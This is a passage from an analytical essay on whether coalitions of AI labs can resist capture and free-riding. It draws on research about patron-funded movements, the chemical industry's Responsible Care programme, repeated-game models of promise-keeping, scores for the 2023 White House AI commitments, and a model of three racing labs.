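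This is a reason to doubt that employee votes would protect a lab coalition from capture. A coalition could let the staff of each lab elect one of its delegates, as steelworkers elected theirs, or could give seats to an outside workers' organisation, as the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety did for trade unions. These delegates would answer to voters. But steelworkers wanted higher wages than their employer wanted to pay, which gave them a steady reason to oppose the company. AI researchers with stock options benefit when their company succeeds, so on some questions they would side with it against the public.

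## Patronage in social movements and their coalitions

Many advocacy groups have no rank-and-file members. They can do without dues because they have a patron, a foundation, company, government or rich individual that funds an organisation without being one of its beneficiaries. Sociologists and political scientists have studied such groups since the 1970s, and their findings bear on the claims that top-down coalitions are fragile and that they are captured. If groups without members tend to fold early, the lack of members probably does make coalitions fragile. If they survive but do what their patrons want, capture is a greater concern than fragility.

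### Organisations that live on patrons

Resource mobilisation theory holds that social movements grow when somebody gathers the money, free time, skilled organisers and access to the press they need, all of which are scarce. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald made this argument in *The Trend of Social Movements in America* (1973) and more fully in a 1977 article. They were responding to scholars who explained movements mainly by grievances, which McCarthy and Zald argued are nearly always plentiful.

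A movement's resources can come from people who don't share its grievance. McCarthy and Zald called supporters who give without expecting to benefit "conscience constituents", such as white northerners who paid for civil rights work in the South. With enough of them, a paid staff can run a movement organisation almost alone. Its leaders work full time and speak for people they have never enrolled. Most of its money comes from outside that group, and its membership is tiny or exists only as a mailing list. *Replacing Members with Managers* (Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner 2011) treats the Children's Defense Fund as the model case. Marian Wright Edelman started it in 1973, and its paid staff lobby in Washington for poor children, who could hardly have organised such an effort themselves.

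McCarthy and Zald expected organisations to have unsteady income if their supporters knew them only through letters. Such supporters have no friends in the group to let down and can stop giving at any time.

The political scientist Jack Walker (not the Walker of the 2011 article) measured how common patrons were in "The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America" (1983). He surveyed associations active in Washington and received 564 replies. About a fifth came from citizens' groups, which are open to anyone who shares the cause, and most of the rest from trade and professional associations. Nearly nine in ten of the citizens' groups had started with outside money, while most business groups had not. Walker concluded that citizens' groups had multiplied in the 1960s and 1970s largely because more patrons were willing to fund them.

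His survey left out groups without members, which presumably depend most on patrons, so he may have understated how much patronage there was. It also covered only groups that still existed in 1980, a weakness he acknowledged, as Walker and colleagues note. A group whose patron lost interest in 1975 might have closed before the survey. The survey is therefore good evidence that patrons help groups start, but poor evidence about how long those groups last.

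### Whether groups without members survive

The sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) is the best-known attempt to compare the outcomes of many protest groups. Gamson drew a random sample of 53 "challenging groups" active in the United States between 1800 and 1945, including craft unions, peace societies and the pro-Nazi German American Bund. He recorded whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice, and whether the people it spoke for gained anything they had wanted. He classed a group as bureaucratic if it had a written constitution, a list of members and at least three levels of organisation, and as centralised if a single leader or headquarters held the power.

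Bureaucratic groups did better than loosely organised ones, centralised groups did better than decentralised ones, and groups that were both bureaucratic and centralised did best. Groups that split into factions usually failed, and centralised groups were less likely to split. These results suggest that firm central control held organisations together more reliably than a powerful rank and file did.

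However, Gamson measured success rather than survival, and a group can last for decades without succeeding, or dissolve once it has won. His definition of bureaucracy also requires a list of members, so his results are of little use for judging organisations without one. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same 53 groups in "The Weakness of Organization" (1980) and disputed Gamson's main finding. He argued that groups succeeded if they did not seek to displace their opponents and tended to succeed during wars and other national crises, while their organisation made little difference. With only 53 cases spread over nearly 150 years, the data cannot really settle the disagreement.

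Suzanne Staggenborg studied survival more directly in "The Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement" (1988). She followed 13 American organisations that supported legal abortion, some national and some based in Illinois, using documents and interviews with leaders and activists. Volunteers started most of them, and paid managers usually arrived later, once there was money to pay them. The managers introduced written procedures, a division of labour and regular fundraising.

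Organisations with these formal procedures survived the years after the Supreme Court legalised abortion in 1973, when volunteers drifted away. Most of the informal ones either dissolved, as the Chicago Women's Liberation Union did, or survived only precariously. The formal organisations also found it easier to work in coalitions, because they could pay someone to attend the meetings. But they preferred lobbying to protest, and the informal groups invented more tactics. Staggenborg's sample is small and covers one movement, and several of the formal survivors had many dues-paying members. Her study therefore shows that paid staff and formal procedures help a group last, but it doesn't show that a group can last without members.

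Theda Skocpol argued in *Diminished Democracy* (2003) that American civic life had moved "from membership to management". For more than a century, she wrote, Americans had joined large federations with local lodges or chapters, where members met, held office and learned to run an organisation. From the 1960s, educated professionals instead founded organisations with a Washington office, an expert staff and supporters recruited by post. She thought this was bad for democracy, because people who only write cheques have no say and learn no political skills. But if managed organisations did replace the old federations, they must have been able to survive without a rank and file.

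Walker and colleagues tested the claim that managers were replacing members. They traced 4,832 organisations through the public affairs section of the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, a directory of national groups. They sorted the organisations by whether they had individual members, member organisations, both or neither, and counted how many were founded each year from 1965 to 1997. They also looked separately at groups concerned with peace, women's issues and human rights. If the claim was right, the share of groups without members should have grown, and founders should have started fewer membership groups after the number of groups without members rose.

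Neither happened on any scale. Membership groups made up between 59 and 69 percent of the total throughout, and the share of groups without members was highest in 1968, before the great expansion of the following decades. In peace and human rights, a rise in the number of groups without members led to more new membership groups the next year. In the women's movement, it led to slightly fewer, but only before 1978. In all three fields, founders started more groups without members when membership groups were numerous.

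Walker and colleagues attribute this to a division of labour. The Industrial Areas Foundation has no members but helps poor neighbourhoods build local organisations that do. The legal defence fund of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) supplied lawyers to a movement whose marchers came from other groups. Organisations without members may therefore depend on the members of other organisations.

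Their statistical test is less conclusive than the steady proportions. Each model uses 33 yearly figures, and the two kinds of group multiplied and declined together, so it is hard to tell which encouraged the other. They also concede that they measured whether a group had members, not what the members did. Membership counts also depend heavily on who is considered a member. In a 1985 survey, the number of affiliations to groups more than doubled when Frank Baumgartner and Jack Walker included people who had only given money. Skocpol could be right that membership has become hollow even if the number of membership groups has held up.

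The same data allow a rough comparison of how long the different types last:

| Who the members are | Median paid staff | Median budget | Mean life span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 4 | $100,000 | 21.9 years |
| Organisations | 4 | $250,000 | 20.5 years |
| Both | 4 | $162,917 | 20.6 years |
| No members | 6 | $318,750 | 19.4 years |

Groups of organisations, which include top-down coalitions, lasted nearly as long on average as groups of individuals. Even groups with no members lasted only two and a half years less. These averages exclude groups that still existed when the records ended. The directory's compilers also took about six years to notice a new organisation, so they missed many that closed early. Groups without members had three times the budget of those with individual members, which may be why they lasted almost as long. A coalition short of both money and members could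 disappear much sooner.

The comparison nonetheless weakens the first claim, that coalitions fragment because they have no rank and file. A rank and file seems to affect an organisation's life span much less than money and professional staff can. Walker and colleagues cite earlier research which found that foundation grants lengthened the lives of membership groups, but that heavy dependence on any one source of income was often a liability.

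A coalition that starts without members is unlikely to acquire them later. The Steel Workers Organizing Committee did acquire them, but only about 1.8 percent of the organisations in the directory changed from having no members to having individual ones, and about as many made the opposite change.

### Whether the patron chooses the direction

A group's programme can match its patron's wishes without the patron having imposed it, though critics tend to assume imposition. A foundation that likes moderate groups may select them without changing anyone's mind, or it may support a group by giving it the means to do what it already preferred. To show control, a critic has to establish what the group was doing or planning before the money arrived, and that it changed course because of the money.

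In "Channeling Black Insurgency" (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert looked for these effects in the American civil rights movement by comparing when foundations made grants with when protests took place, from the 1950s to 1980. The grants came mostly after the protests had grown, so patrons had not created the movement, although a simple reading of McCarthy and Zald might suggest they had. Most of the money went to professional organisations and to older, moderate ones, and little reached the militants who had led the sit-ins and marches.

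This is mainly evidence of selection. Two years earlier, Herbert Haines had traced the income of major civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and found a similar pattern, with outside donors giving more to the moderate groups as other groups became more radical. Selection can still make a movement as a whole more moderate, without any single organisation changing its position, if the moderates can afford lawyers and offices and the militants cannot. Jenkins and Eckert called this channelling. They did not think it had ended the protests, which declined for other reasons as well, and they credited the professional groups with helping to put new laws into practice.

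Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, makes the stronger claim that a foundation changed the course of the NAACP itself. She calls this "movement capture", in which private funders use their money to put pressure on the decisions of civil rights organisations that need it. She thinks funders have the most influence when an organisation is young and has few other donors, or when it is in financial trouble.

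The funder was the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, which was about as radical a patron as an American organisation could find. Charles Garland, a young heir, had refused his inheritance because he thought private property caused most unrest and unhappiness. John Fabian Witt's lecture *Garland's Million, or the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (2022) recounts how Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the novelist Upton Sinclair wrote to persuade him to take the money and give it to a board of advisers.

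In 1916 the NAACP began a major campaign against lynching and mob violence, which its leaders saw as the main obstacle to their other goals. By 1925 it was badly short of money and had no other large donor in prospect for that work. The Garland Fund then offered the biggest donation the organisation had ever received, but tied it to education. After 1930 the NAACP turned to the lawsuits against segregated schools that ended in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court ruling of 1954. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Philanthropy Captures Social Movements*, Francis said that historians' usual account of this as a happy partnership is not accurate.

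Francis's method suits the question better than a comparison of totals would. She compared the archives of the NAACP and the fund, looking for places where the two accounts differ. She also classified the subjects discussed at NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940 to compare the years before the fund, the years of its growing influence and the decade after the grant. This establishes what the NAACP cared about before the money came, which is necessary to show that the fund controlled the organization.

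Several facts complicate Francis's conclusion. James Weldon Johnson, who ran the NAACP during the 1920s, also sat on the Garland Fund's board, so funder and recipient were not fully separate. The Senate had blocked the anti-lynching bill in 1922, and lynchings fell substantially over the decade. Either might have led the NAACP to reconsider its priorities. The NAACP also did not abandon the issue. Its next leader, Walter White, lobbied Congress for a new anti-lynching law through much of the 1930s. Because of the Depression, the fund paid only a fraction of the $100,000 it had promised, yet the school lawsuits continued. Legal History Blog's *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020) announced a debate between Francis and Witt about the case, titled "Movement Capture or Movement Strategy?"

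Francis makes a good case that the NAACP's leaders initially had a different preference from the fund's, and that the terms of the grant followed the fund's. It is harder for her to show that the NAACP would otherwise have kept its campaign against lynching at the top of its agenda for another twenty years.

Even if Francis is right throughout, the Garland Fund's steering of the NAACP was not capture in the sense used for industry bodies, because the NAACP was not trying to restrain the fund. The AI labs that pay for a forum are also the companies it should restrain, so a lab that steered the forum in the way Francis describes would be capturing it.

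"How Foundations Shape Social Movements" (Tim Bartley, 2007) describes a subtler kind of influence. In the early 1990s environmental groups were campaigning against tropical deforestation, some of them through boycotts. Some American foundations came to favour certification, in which an independent body inspects a forest and lets its owner label the timber as well managed. They coordinated their grants to build up the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets the standards, and the organisations around it. They also funded activist groups whose protests gave retailers a reason to buy certified wood.

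Radical groups did not have to become moderate to take part, and some kept protesting, so selection explains little here. Bartley also does not describe a funder forcing an organisation to drop its programme. The foundations made one course of action much easier than the others, and groups with quite different aims found it useful. Some no doubt preferred it anyway. This influence is hard to detect from inside any single grantee, because each can truthfully say that nobody told it what to do.

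### What keeps coalitions together

Coalitions face another difficulty because their members have their own organisations to keep alive. "Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement" (Staggenborg, 1986) reports that groups that normally competed for donors and attention worked together when they faced a serious threat or an unusual opportunity. Once the pressure eased, their old disagreements over ideology and money returned. The SEIU's return to the AFL-CIO when the unions expected a hostile government fits this pattern.

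A coalition that raises funds from the same donors as its members competes with them, and one that relies on its members' staff takes those people away from the members' own work. An outside patron can relieve both problems, which helps explain why patronage and durability so often go together. But with a patron's support, the coalition's staff have less need to keep the ordinary members content.

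"Coalitions of Contention" (2006), Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy's study of the alliances behind the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, distinguishes coalitions formed for one event from those meant to endure. Groups planning a march need to agree on little more than a date and a route. Members of an enduring coalition have to commit resources over years and give up some freedom of action, and each will do so only if it believes the others will keep their commitments. Levi and Murphy therefore stress agreeing in advance on rules about who decides and who pays. Such rules matter most to the smaller members, who otherwise have to trust the large ones.

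"Social Movement Coalitions" (2017), by Nella Van Dyke and Bryan Amos, reviews research on how coalitions form, last and succeed. It emphasizes personal ties, especially through people who belong to more than one group and can explain each side to the other. Scholars have studied how coalitions form much more than how they survive, and much of the work on survival consists of case studies. The conditions thought to help coalitions are plausible, but nobody can say how much each one contributes.

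Labs in a safety forum have plenty of money, and they have many personal ties since researchers often move between them. They have less of a shared threat, unless they fear regulation more than they fear each other. They find it hardest to agree on rules that bind the strongest member.

### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

A new coalition outside the industry, announced on 15 September 2026 in Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026), shows how these findings apply in practice. It is far too new for anyone to know whether it will last, but its basic structure is already visible.

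The Pro-Human AI Coalition says it has more than 50 member organisations in technology, philanthropy, advocacy, policy and research across four continents. Members include the Atlantic Council, AI Safety Asia and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, design safer and more open AI systems, help countries other than the United States and China cooperate, develop campaign messages and encourage demand for better products.

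Its five co-founders include Tomicah Tillemann, the chief executive, and Lara Galinsky, the executive director. The other three are Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty; Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI; and Max Henderson, a co-founder of Ergo Impact. Those three organisations hold a majority of the five seats on the steering committee. The other two seats belong to the Omidyar Network, a philanthropy, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

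Some of the committee's members are wealthy. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the Omidyar Network among the ten foundations behind the programme, whose pooled fund was to make grants in 2026. The Future of Life Institute ran an $8 million advertising campaign earlier that year, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. A small policy group might hesitate to quarrel with such wealthy members, particularly if it hoped for a grant from one of them.

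None of this shows who pays for the coalition itself. To judge how much power the founders have, an outsider would need to know what each of them contributes, who appoints the steering committee, whether the other members can vote it out, and whether any grants carry conditions. Levi and Murphy's work suggests the voting rules will matter most once the members disagree.

The coalition has a common opponent. Its home page contrasts the lobbyists of "Big AI" with a coalition for humanity, and a powerful adversary can hold very different groups together for a while. The coalition also has people who bridge groups. The Future of Life Institute helped coordinate the separate Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) presents the declaration as the work of conservative, progressive and civil society groups. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists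 the AFL-CIO among its supporters, and Dawn names the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. These unions have rank-and-file members, but they did not join the coalition by signing the declaration.

Showing that the founders had diverted the coalition would be difficult, because they chose its purpose and it had no earlier programme to abandon. The forest certification case is the closer parallel, since there too patrons built something new and invited others to use it. Evidence of control would have to come from the member organisations, many of which had their own priorities before September 2026. If several of them received the founders' money and soon dropped work the founders disliked, that would resemble what Francis says happened to the NAACP.

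## Free-riding among a few large rivals

Labs are rich enough to fund a coalition without a patron, so lack of money is unlikely to end one. Free-riding is a more serious weakness, because a lab can break its own promises and still benefit from those the others keep. The damage depends largely on how many members a coalition has and whether they compete with each other.

### Why small groups can manage without compulsion

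The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it when the result would be a common good, which everyone in the group enjoys once somebody has supplied it. In a large group, one member's contribution makes almost no difference, so a self-interested member leaves the others to supply the good. Olson concluded that large groups need either compulsion, such as mandatory union membership, or a reward that only contributors receive, such as cheap insurance.

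In a small group, one member may gain enough from a shared good to pay for it alone. Suppose a safety standard is worth 100 to an industry and costs 30 to develop. A firm with two-fifths of the industry gains 40 from it, so it will pay the 30 even if nobody else contributes. If the industry is ten equal firms, each gains only 10 and none will pay alone. They may still share the cost, because ten firms are few enough to see who has stopped paying and threaten to stop too. Olson noticed that the largest member of a small group often bears most of the cost while the small ones contribute little.

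By this reasoning, the labs should do well at limiting free-riding, because there are only a few of them, each is very large, and each would suffer badly if a disaster turned the public against AI.

But Olson recognised that competitors are a harder case. A group that lobbies for a tax cut welcomes newcomers, who share the cost and take nothing from the existing members. When firms agree to limit production, however, one firm can take the sales another gives up. Such an agreement usually needs every firm in the market, so a firm that refuses to join has great bargaining power.

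The same example shows how rivalry weakens the argument. The large firm was willing to spend 30 to gain 40. If the work also delays its products and lets rivals take business worth 15, the standard costs it 45, which is more than it gains. A lab that promises to hold back a finished model risks losing business this way, but one that contributes to a research fund hardly does. That may be why labs have found it easier to fund safety research jointly than to agree to delays.

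### Keeping members and keeping influence

Philippe Schmitter and Wolfgang Streeck's *The Organization of Business Interests* (1981) describes how a business association is pulled between its members and the government. It has to give firms enough to make them join and stay, so it has to remain close to what they want. To influence officials, it has to go beyond repeating its members' complaints and offer reliable information, a common position and some assurance that its members will do as it has promised. But if it disciplines its members to please officials, it may lose them.

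Lobbying makes the first pull stronger, because firms outside an association also benefit when it defeats a costly law. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, asked why any association would impose rules on firms that could do without the association. She found such codes in industries that the public and the government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Firms in those industries accept some policing because they badly need somebody to vouch for them. If this applies to AI, labs will accept more policing when they expect legislation or public anger, and less when that threat seems to have passed.

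### When a joint promise is worth keeping

The theory of repeated games gives a condition under which a self-interested firm keeps such a promise. It treats the firm as choosing again in every period, which might be a month or a year, whether to keep the promise or cheat. Five quantities matter:

- T is what the firm earns in a period if it cheats while the others keep the promise.
- R is what it earns in a period if everyone keeps the promise.
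- P is what it earns in a period after the promise has broken down.
- q is the chance that the others detect cheating in the period when it happens.
- d is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm gives to the next period compared with the present one.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. The simplest version assumes that detected cheating ends restraint permanently and that undetected cheating has no consequences.

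A firm that cheats once gains T − R immediately. If the others find out, it then earns P instead of R in every later period. The loss is worth d(R − P) today for the next period, d²(R − P) for the one after, and so on, which adds up to d(R − P)/(1 − d). Since the others find out with probability q, the firm keeps its promise if

T − R ≤ d·q·(R − P)/(1 − d).

A firm that planned to cheat in every period until somebody caught it would face the same condition. Solving for d gives the least weight on the future at which the promise holds:

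d ≥ (T − R) / [(T − R) + q(R − P)].

With R = 3 and P = 1, the thresholds are:

| Payoff from cheating (T) | Detection certain (q = 1) | Detection one time in four (q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.75 | about 0.92 |

Audits work by raising q. When T is 5, moving from occasional to certain detection makes the promise worth keeping for much less patient firms. But an audit raises q only if the other members learn the result, because a confidential report to the lab that cheated gives nobody else a reason to respond. If T is 9 and a firm's d is 0.7, even certain detection does not make the promise worth keeping, and somebody would have to reduce the profit from cheating or add a penalty.

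A race with a large prize increases T, and it can also reduce d, because the weight a firm puts on the next period includes the chance that there will be one. A firm that discounts the future by only 5 percent per period, but sees a 20 percent chance that the race will end before the next one, has a d of 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. That is too low for the promise to hold when T is 5 and the chance of detection is one in four. If the firms know which period will be the last, nobody can punish cheating in it, so nobody expects the others to keep the promise then. They then have no reason to keep it in the period before, and so on back to the start. A lab may think the last period is close if it believes that the first company to automate AI research will lead permanently.

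### Where this model fails

The calculation treats the firms as identical. In practice each has its own threshold, and the promise lasts only as long as the most tempted firm keeps it. A lab that is behind gains less from joint restraint, because the others' restraint does not help it catch up if it must hold back too. If its R is 2 rather than 3, with T at 5, its threshold under perfect detection rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so it may break the promise even when the leaders would find it easy to keep.

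Entrants cause similar trouble over time. A new company that has promised nothing can win customers from members that are holding back, so the value of R falls for all members. Even if none of them cheats, they may decide together that restraint is no longer worthwhile.

Mistaken accusations also matter, because the punishment in the model is so harsh. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each period that members wrongly believe somebody has cheated, and that real cheating raises the chance of a breakdown to 25 percent. The threshold for T = 5 then rises from 0.8 to about 0.87. Even if nobody ever cheats, restraint lasts only twenty periods on average. Members could instead suspend restraint temporarily, but a milder punishment deters less.

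Some false accusations might be deliberate. Pitofsky warned in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that self-regulation can let companies harm rivals they fear they cannot beat in the market, often out of public sight. He was chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, and generally favoured self-regulation with clear and fair procedures.

Rivals may also fail to carry out the punishment. Once restraint has broken down, all the labs, including the one that cheated, would be better off restoring it. A lab that expects its rivals to see this has less to fear from being caught. The threat is especially doubtful when the punishment is to resume a dangerous race, because a lab that believes racing could kill people would also be endangering itself.

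### What happened in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, is the best-studied test of these ideas. The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created it in October 1989. A leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a good reputation would benefit every company in the industry.

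Every member of the association, about 180 firms, had to adopt the programme's six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. The codes required a firm to have a plan for reducing waste, but did not specify how much to reduce it. Firms assessed their own progress each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the programme's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but had expelled none.

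Firms with poor records may join such a programme to hide among better ones, and firms of any quality may join and then do little. These problems need different remedies, because a stricter admission test keeps out firms with poor records but does nothing about members that stop trying once they are in.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested for both. They used data from the US government's register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 chemical facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. To measure how clean each firm was for its kind of business, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

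Larger firms, well-known firms and firms that specialised in chemicals were more likely to belong to the programme. This fits Olson's argument, since a company like Du Pont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it may gain by joining even if others free-ride. But firms that polluted more than comparable ones were also more likely to belong, so the programme did include weak performers.

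The evidence of weak effort is less certain. In one set of estimates, members reduced their relative emissions significantly more slowly than non-members. In another, which controlled for fixed differences between firms, the effect was no longer statistically significant, but those estimates relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that membership had not sped up improvement than that it had slowed it. They also considered whether members had simply reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

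Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, firms outside the programme improved faster than they had before, while members kept improving at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggested, as one explanation, that the programme turned public attention towards the firms that had not joined.

The association had few ways to force its members to do better. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains that fines raise antitrust concerns and that competition law forbids members to organise a boycott of a rival. Expulsion is the main penalty left, and a firm can avoid it by resigning. Lenox thinks the largest companies kept the programme going despite these limits. They had enough to gain from the industry's reputation to tolerate the firms that stayed outside and the members that did little. If Dow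 or Du Pont had left, the programme probably would not have survived.

Expulsion may still help keep out weak joiners. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in a 2003 study of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox, at least one programme tended to attract dirtier firms, while another was more likely to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that did not attract dirtier firms had a record of expelling members that broke the rules. He is right to present this connection as speculation, because four programmes in different industries differ in many ways besides their use of expulsion.

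Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) provided stronger evidence about effort in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join Responsible Care. They predicted membership partly from the features of a firm's other plants, which should affect the firm's decision to join but not pollution at the plant being studied. Plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not.

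If the correction works, the difference cannot be explained by weak firms joining, and membership itself made firms less careful. But the correction may not work completely, because a badly managed company is likely to have problems at all its plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate about voluntary pollution programmes in general, in which some researchers find them quite effective.

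The programme apparently did better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study of 2,963 plants, estimates that membership reduced accidents by about three per hundred plants a year, or roughly two-thirds. Each accident studied caused at least one death or three hospital admissions. The same association ran both parts of the programme, so the difference probably comes from the firms' own incentives. An explosion destroys the owner's plant and is hard to conceal, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A safety code for AI might similarly work better for accidents that hurt the lab itself than for risks the lab imposes on everyone else.

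In 2002 the industry answered Lenox's criticism, in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, by pointing to a modernised management system and a new compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 it required every member to obtain certification from an independent third party. A change like this should raise q in the repeated game, and it lets researchers study the effect of better auditing on firms that were already members. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* uses it to study accidents at 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, with similar facilities outside the programme as the comparison group. This method avoids confusing the effect of certification with that of membership, but it would still attribute to certification the effects of anything else that changed only for members around 2005.

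King later viewed the programme more favourably. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that changes to the programme seemed to have had a positive effect, and that participants were now more likely to have management systems that reduced the generation of toxic chemicals. This is encouraging evidence that a weak programme can improve, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from outside certification.

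Responsible Care may have protected the chemical industry's reputation even though it did little about emissions. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and less after the industry formed Responsible Care. Firms therefore had a reason to keep the programme whether or not it made them cleaner. A lab coalition could last for the same reason, if membership protected each lab from the consequences of another's accident.

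### The promises of 2023

Seven AI companies made similar promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies complied, and there was no penalty if they did not.

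Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and checked each one against evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole group settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent.

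Companies scored well where openness helped them. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of testing for every kind of risk the commitments named, or of sharing non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives the average score for this as 17 percent and the body gives 22.9 percent, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure.

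Free-riding would produce this pattern, but so would secrecy. A company has strong reasons of its own to protect its weights from thieves and good reasons not to publish how it does so. A low score for protecting weights means that the company disclosed little, and it may have done more than it disclosed. High scores also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for watermarking images and sound even if those companies made no models that produced either. They also credited Meta with protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

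The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership itself accounts for some of this gap, because a company could earn a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and most of those that earned it did so through the Forum. But each item adds only about 3 percentage points to a score, so even two or three such items would account for less than a third of the gap.

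On this measure, the Forum has attracted strong companies, unlike Responsible Care. But its members are also the largest and most closely watched developers, so they had more reason to publish safety documents whether or not they belonged. Nobody scored the companies before they joined the Forum or signed the commitments, so the figures cannot show that either made any of them try harder. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require each company to report what it has changed.

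In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and rated the labs' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. He made the ratings alone and invites others to check them. He also notes that the labs chose to make the commitments voluntary, so the weakness may not come from the difficulty of overseeing advanced AI.

### A model of three racing labs

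In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (November 2026) asked how much faster competing labs would go than labs bound by a common rule. His model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three equal labs spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and decides how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. Slower progress gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, which usually reduces the danger.

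Labs in the model go too fast for two reasons. First, a catastrophe would ruin all of them, but each lab counts only its own loss and so ignores two-thirds of the harm its speed does to the group. Second, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the reduction in danger that a lab must see before it will accept one more month of delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is about 1.39 over the whole period at full speed and corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. For a racing lab the hurdle is

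N·r + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the value of a head start and π the prize's share of what is at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the lab accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by about 0.083. A common rule that served the three labs' joint interest would accept the delay for a cut of only 0.0025. The consequences are large:

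| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The middle row is close to Olson's original problem, since the labs still ignore the harm they do to each other but no longer gain by beating each other. They go nearly as slowly as under the common rule, as one might expect of a very small group with a great deal to lose. By this calculation, rivalry accounts for most of the gap between racing and the common rule, but its share depends on which change is made first. If each lab first counts the full harm its own research does but still competes for the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent. Averaged over both orders, rivalry accounts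 for about 65 percent of the gap.

A voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold in this model, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. If only one lab slows to the common pace, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the rule achieves when it binds all three labs.

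Labs respond to greater safety by going faster, which offsets part of the benefit of safety audits. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, while the labs raise the share they spend on research to 75 percent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. He finds that labs would slow to the common pace if each immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, because then none could get ahead. But real labs keep some research private, and publication would also help foreign competitors.

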